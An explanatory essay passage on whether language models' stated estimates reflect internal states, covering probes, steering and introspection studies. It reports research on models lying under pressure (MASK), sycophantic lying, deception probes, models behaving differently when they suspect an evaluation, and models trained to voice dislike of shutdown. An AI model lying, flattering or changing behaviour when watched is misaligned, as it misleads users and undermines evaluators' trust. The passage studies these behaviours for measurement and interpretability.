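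A reader objected in the comments on *Consciousness Cluster* that the model's new preferences follow from its claim to be conscious. People who write about conscious beings generally think that they deserve moral consideration, which readily suggests that they should also have privacy and a right to life. On this view, the model has learned to speak as a certain kind of character and draws that character's other preferences from its training text. In the terms of the equation, nobody has a T for any of these statements, so the experiment can show only that training a model to make one report changes its other reports.

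If a model says it is conscious, dislikes being shut down and wants to keep its memories, the three statements are not independent pieces of evidence. Telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, with no additional training, shifted its stated preferences in generally the same directions as training did, and much more strongly. So such reports can shift a lot without any change in the model's beliefs about itself.

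Ishikawa and colleagues trained five small models to answer questions such as "Do you fear death?" in a humanlike way. They rewarded the models for strongly expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness, regardless of whether the models had any, and they make no claim about whether the models do. For comparison, they trained the same models with the rewards reversed, which made them more machinelike. This controls for the general damage that narrow training does to a model's abilities.

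The humanlike versions resisted a user's mistaken opinion better than the machinelike ones but answered questions less truthfully. It is hard to tell which version changed, because the comparison would look the same if the humanlike training did nothing and the reversed training made models more sycophantic.

### Wrong counts without a motive

A model can make large errors in a consistent direction without any incentive. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models had answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered versions, their accuracy was 17 percent overall and 2 percent for animals with an extra leg. Overall, 76 percent of their answers about the altered versions matched the normal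 object instead.

Newer models do better but still make this error. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, mostly with small numbers of parts to count. The models' average accuracy fell from 92 percent on the normal pictures to 50 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 99 and 98 percent. In about three quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count for that object. Warning them that some images were digitally altered raised accuracy by only 4 points. However, probes suggest that models often encode more of the correct information than they use, which the next section discusses.

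The models' answers moved toward the usual number whether the experimenters had added parts or removed them, as they would if the models were relying on what they expected to see. A preference for more legs, or for fewer, should push all the answers the same way, and nobody would say that the models want birds to have two. Their errors are more like those in McCurdy's account of coins, where people rely on a remembered size instead of looking carefully.

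To separate expectation from motive, an experimenter needs a case where the two would lead to different answers. The giraffe question partly does this, because a model has no reason to expect more spots when a high number helps a good cause. With the normal pictures in the counting studies, a model would give the right answer whether it counted or remembered, so 92 percent accuracy doesn't show how much it counted.

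### What counts as a sample

A thousand answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a thousand participants. If GPT-4o had the same 44.5 percent chance of lying on every run of every MASK prompt, it would lie at least once in ten runs on 99.7 percent of the prompts. It actually did so on 63 percent. Some prompts nearly always produce a lie and others never do, so more runs of the same prompts reveal little about how the model would respond to new ones.

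What counts as one observation depends on the conclusion. Asking the same question repeatedly shows how the model tends to answer that question. A claim about estimates in general needs many different questions, and Betley and colleagues used only nine in the donation experiment. Treating every answer to those nine questions as independent would be the same mistake as counting 200 knob settings by ten children as 200 independent observations.

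Pate and colleagues matched the number of model outputs to the number of human participants, with at least 44 for each condition. Outputs from one model with one prompt differ only through the randomness in how the model chooses words. Forty-four of them are therefore more like one person answering the same question 44 times, with no memory of the earlier answers, than like 44 people with different upbringings, knowledge and opinions.

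When a study tests what a kind of training does, each training run counts as one observation. Ishikawa and colleagues trained each model five times in each direction, from different random starting points, and looked at how much the results varied. Five is a small sample, but with only one run in each direction they could not have distinguished an effect of the training from an accident of the starting point.

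### Recognizing the experiment

Models' training data includes a great deal of psychology, so they may have learned an experiment's usual result before they are tested. All five models in the study by Vo and colleagues could name classic illusions, such as the Ebbinghaus illusion, and give the usual question and textbook answer for each. When the researchers altered the figures, for instance by making the two central circles different sizes, the models were right only 24 percent of the time, because they usually gave the textbook answer. An experimenter who used only the original figures would have concluded that the models judged sizes well.

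The political studies that Pate and colleagues repeated date from 2013 to 2016, and some of the models may have been trained on text about them. If so, recognizing the studies should have moved the models' answers toward the published results. The answers didn't match those results, which suggests that the models were not simply repeating them.

A model can also change its answers because it detects that it is being tested, even if it can't identify the test. Most models in the donation experiment identified the bet as an attempt to manipulate them, and some open-weight models (which anyone can download) considered that the prompt might be an evaluation. When Betley and colleagues added a note that the prompt was an evaluation, the bias fell on average. Their figures could therefore understate the bias in ordinary use, at least for models that suspected a test.

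The coin experiment would be a poor test of a model. Psychologists have written about it since 1947, so a model that gave larger sizes for more valuable coins might be repeating published findings about children. A better test would use an invented currency, describe the tokens in enough detail for the model to work out their sizes, and make the smaller tokens more valuable in half of the trials. The published result would then help little in guessing the answers, though a model might still recognize the idea behind the experiment.

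## Evidence from inside the model

Bruner and Goodman could record only the knob settings each child chose, but a language model's developers can record every number it computes while producing an answer. They can also rerun the model with some of those numbers changed and check whether the answer changes. Outside researchers can do this only with models they can download, so most of the evidence below comes from models much smaller than the leading ones.

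A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment the model has read. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. None of them is labeled "chance of success", so researchers need a way to find an estimate among them, if there is one.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations:

reading = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

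Here the h's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) describes a typical use. The researchers gave the model number sequences to find out whether its activations encoded the step from one number to the next. They recorded the activations at one position in each sequence and chose the weights that brought the probe's readings closest to the true steps in 4,500 sequences. They then tested the probe on 500 new sequences.

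The new cases matter because a probe with 4,096 weights can closely fit its training cases by chance. Even if the activations had nothing to do with the answers, the best weights would account for about 91 percent of the variation in 4,500 training cases (4,096 divided by 4,499), but they would fail on new cases. As a further check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on shuffled answers.

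The last step is to compare the probe's reading with the model's report. Suppose a probe for a model's chance of fixing a bug uses only two activations:

reading = 10 + 20h₁ + 5h₂

A programmer asks the model for the chance in neutral words, then asks again and says they hope the number is high. The table shows two possible results of the second question.

| Question | h₁ | h₂ | Probe reading | Report |
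|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| With pressure: only the report moves | 1.5 | 4 | 60 | 80 |
| With pressure: both move | 3 | 2 | 80 | 80 |

If the report changes but the probe's reading doesn't, the pressure has changed both activations but not their weighted sum, and the extra 20 points look like response bias. If the report and the reading both change, the internal estimate seems to have changed. Either conclusion assumes that the probe measures the internal estimate rather than something that usually accompanies it.

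### Numbers that models encode but don't report

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven small open models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right 50 to 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and two of them almost always named the second number. Linear probes on the same models' activations picked the larger number 93 to 99 percent of the time.

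This looks like an error only in the models' stated answers. The probes can't simply have been picking up the answers the models were about to give, because those answers were often wrong. But the comparison was not quite even. The models answered from a prompt with one worked example, while the probes used activations from a prompt without it. The probes had also been trained on the task.

A probe may even compare two numbers that the model never compared. If the activations contain the size of each number separately, the probe's weighted sum can subtract one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues partly address this problem. In four of the seven models, a probe trained to pick the larger number did much better on close pairs than probes that estimated the numbers' sizes or their ratio. The researchers infer that those four models had made the comparison.

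The probes for size transferred poorly. For Mistral 7B, a probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² (the share of the variation that the readings account for) of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary decimals. The typical error was 2.3 percent on artificial prompts but 19 percent on numbers in scientific papers. A probe with a 19 percent error could not detect a 2-hour bias in a single estimate of a 100-hour battery's life. Averaging many readings would help only if the probe's errors did not tend in the same direction.

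When a linear probe fails, the model may still hold the information in another form. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes did badly on three-digit arithmetic, while other kinds recovered the model's output accurately. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes based on sine waves read numbers better than ordinary regression. More flexible probes find more information, but they can also do more of the calculation themselves instead of reading the result from the model.

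### Probes for truth

A probe that could detect whether a model treats a statement as true would improve on MASK, which had to take the model's neutral answers as its beliefs. Such probes work very well on the kind of material they were trained on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 out of 1, and probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four.

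The same probes failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to agree with the user. This is a serious gap for studying response bias, since pressure to please is one of its most likely causes. A probe trained on all the types together did detect it, so the activations contained the information, but investigators would need labeled examples of such lies to train the probe. Post-training seems to contribute to the problem, since probes transferred between sycophancy and other types of truth much better in models that had not yet been post-trained.

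Other studies disagree about how far truth probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that they mostly fail on new tasks, although probes trained on one set of trivia questions worked on others. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper calls nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. This uses the word loosely. Two random directions among thousands of dimensions would have a similarity very close to 0, so probes with a similarity of 0.4 would be much more alike than expected by chance.

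Small details of the training task can affect how well a probe transfers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task reached an AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements, while a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred weakly. Adding instructions to the prompt changed how the probes transferred.

Part of the trouble may be that many of the models are weak. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes still worked when statements were negated. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the probes that missed sycophantic lies were also used on a 70B model.

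Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar problem with probes for deception, which responded to spurious cues and raised false alarms on honest answers. A single general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They recommend building a probe for the specific type of deception being looked for.

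### Probes for motivated reasoning

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already written into the model's reply, or a tag marking one option as correct. They labeled the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if the model would have chosen that option anyway. They left out responses whose written reasoning mentioned the hint.

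Before the model had written anything, the researchers' non-linear probes predicted which answers would switch, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.82. Once the reasoning was complete, the probes separated motivated from aligned answers better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did by reading the whole text. The researchers apparently trained a new probe for each combination of model, question set and hint, so these figures don't measure how well a probe would work on a combination it wasn't trained on. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the method works beyond multiple-choice questions with planted hints.

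They detected an influence that the written reasoning leaves out, but "motivated" is a strong word for it. The hints gave the models nothing to gain, and an expert's opinion is a good reason to change an answer.

The probe result still bears on whether a model has an estimate that differs from its report. Motivated and aligned answers both match the hint, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting which answer the model is about to give. It may have detected traces of the answer the model would have given without the hint. Or it may have detected whether the hinted option was correct, which would also help separate the two kinds of answer because a model's answer without a hint is often correct.

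### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activation steering tests for use by changing the activations and checking whether the report follows:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The list of numbers v is usually the difference between the average activations in two sets of examples, such as confident and unconfident answers, and α sets the strength of the change.

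*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments on a model that answered a question and then stated its confidence. Changing the activations just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, while changing them at the answer's first word fragment had no effect. This suggests that the model computes its confidence around the time it answers, stores it, and retrieves it when it has to give a number. If so, the model forms an internal estimate before it reports one, at least for confidence.

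The confidence a model states may differ from that estimate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes work by Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's activations encode its accuracy and its stated confidence in unrelated directions. It also cites a study that traced inflated confidence in wrong answers to particular circuits. If the coding models that overestimated their success work the same way, part of their overconfidence is response bias. A possible remedy, described in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), is to read the accuracy signal and steer the stated confidence to match it.

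But steering has the same ambiguity as a knob setting. It may raise stated confidence by raising the internal estimate or by strengthening a habit of giving high numbers. To tell these apart, an experimenter can look at another behavior that should depend on the estimate, such as whether the model declines to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) takes this approach with Google's Gemma 3 27B and concludes that internal confidence signals drive the model's decisions to abstain, which a habit of giving high numbers would not explain.

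### Whether models can report their own states

If a model could read its own internal estimates reliably, users could ask for them. Researchers call this ability privileged access, meaning that the model's report depends on internal information that an outside observer lacks. An accurate report is not enough to show privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that guesses the randomness setting used to generate its own text, when a different model that sees the same prompt and text can guess just as well.

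Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by training models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model given the same training on Llama's behavior, was correct 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o was also better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o's behavior (49.4 percent against 36.6 percent). But Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer in response to a hint or a challenge from the user (74.5 percent for Llama, 76.5 percent for GPT-4o), which is the kind of self-knowledge that would help most with response bias.

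Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better only because no other model is as similar to it. They asked 21 models which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. Some of the models differed only in the random starting point of their training. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, and no correlation exceeded 0.25.

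The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction. In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training, and the model's predictions then matched its new behavior more often (35.4 percent) than its old behavior (21.7 percent). But they propose that a model could do this by working out what it would answer and describing the result, which would not require inspecting an estimate it already had.

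Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used steering to set the internal state that a model was asked to report. Lindsey added the pattern of activations associated with a word such as "dust" while a Claude model answered whether it detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before the word had appeared in its answer, and then named the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials.

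The models on general release raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though a true rate of up to about 3 percent would be consistent with that result. Some versions with different post-training, meant to reduce refusals, often raised false alarms. Models without any post-training did no better overall than their false alarms would predict. Injecting the same patterns before unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more yes answers, so the injections were not simply making the model more likely to say yes.

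At these rates, only a "yes" is very informative. If Opus 4.1 detects 20 of 100 injections and raises no false alarms in 100 trials without one, just 100 of its 180 "no" answers are right, or 56 percent.

Later studies repeated the experiment with open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that a Qwen and a Llama model detected many injections and raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. But they often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common wrong answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection inside Qwen-32B, even though the model tended to deny it in its written answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the yes-or-no question was a poor test for Llama 3.1 8B, because an injection could shift the answer without any introspection. But the model could identify which of two sentences had received the stronger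 injection.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, frequently reported this prompted obsession as an injected thought. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, they failed to distinguish the two manipulations. Their original success may therefore have come from detecting that something was odd.

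Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and Lindsey had also suggested that an anomaly detector might explain the result. Such a detector would still respond to the model's internal state, but it would be of little use to someone who wants a number, because detecting that an estimate is unusual is different from reading its value.

### What a probe may be reading

A probe's reading can match the truth because it depends on some feature of the question rather than on the model's estimate. Singh and colleagues found this in a study where Llama 3 70B had to classify how strongly it held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, against a false claim in the prompt. The model was right 46 percent of the time, while a probe that received only the names "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them, was right 50 percent. They suspect that the probe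 relied on simple properties such as how common the names are. Investigators can check for this by training a second probe on the raw input. If it does as well as the probe on later layers, the result is not evidence of what the model has computed.

A probe's reading may also reflect what a speaker in the text would say. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying conversations to a Gemma model, including one in which an AI came to describe itself as a god. The probe's readings of true and false answers reversed for questions tied to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for unrelated factual questions. The stable readings partly address the worry that probes only track a character, but a conversation about the model could still affect readings of its self-estimates.

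The probe may instead be reading what the model is about to say. If so, its reading and the model's answer will always change together, and every response bias will look like a change in the internal estimate. To check for this, investigators need cases where the model's answer is wrong, as it often was in the number comparisons. The arithmetic study also provides such cases, since its probes could recover the model's upcoming output and, separately, whether that output was wrong.

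### One internal estimate or several

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) give reasons to doubt that a model's ratings of its own state come from a single internal estimate. They built probes for four states, such as happy versus sad, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In 100 conversations per model, they asked the model at every turn to rate its state from 0 to 9, and read the probe before and after the question.

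Even where rating and probe were clearly related, the probe's reading before the question accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in ratings, while the reading after it accounted for 13.6 percent. Asking the question moved the reading by about three standard deviations, and so did asking how long the last reply was. The ratings were also not very specific. There were only 9 cases out of 32 in which a rating was most closely related to the probe for the state it was supposed to describe.

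Steering changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 cases, so the ratings carried some information. But they seem to depend mostly on a state that arises when the model is asked the question. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the later reading may partly reflect the rating the model is about to give. If so, even 13.6 percent overstates how much the ratings reveal about any separate state.

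Confidence is a more favorable case. In the Gemma study, activations just before the answer accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the model's stated confidence and 58 percent of the variation in a second, calibrated measure of confidence. The two predictions were largely independent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* treats both measures as partial readings of one richer internal representation. That could answer the doubt about a single estimate, but thousands of activations could also encode two separate estimates.

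*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that an internal state should count as a belief only if it meets several standards to a sufficient degree. These include accuracy, use by the model, and uniformity, which means that the same representation works across different subjects. A model that represented truth one way for numbers and another way for cities would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Many truth probes transfer poorly between subjects, which fits that description, although better probes might still find a common representation. Until they do, an investigator who reports "the internal estimate" has to specify the layer, the position in the text and the kind of question, because a probe elsewhere in the same model may give a different number.
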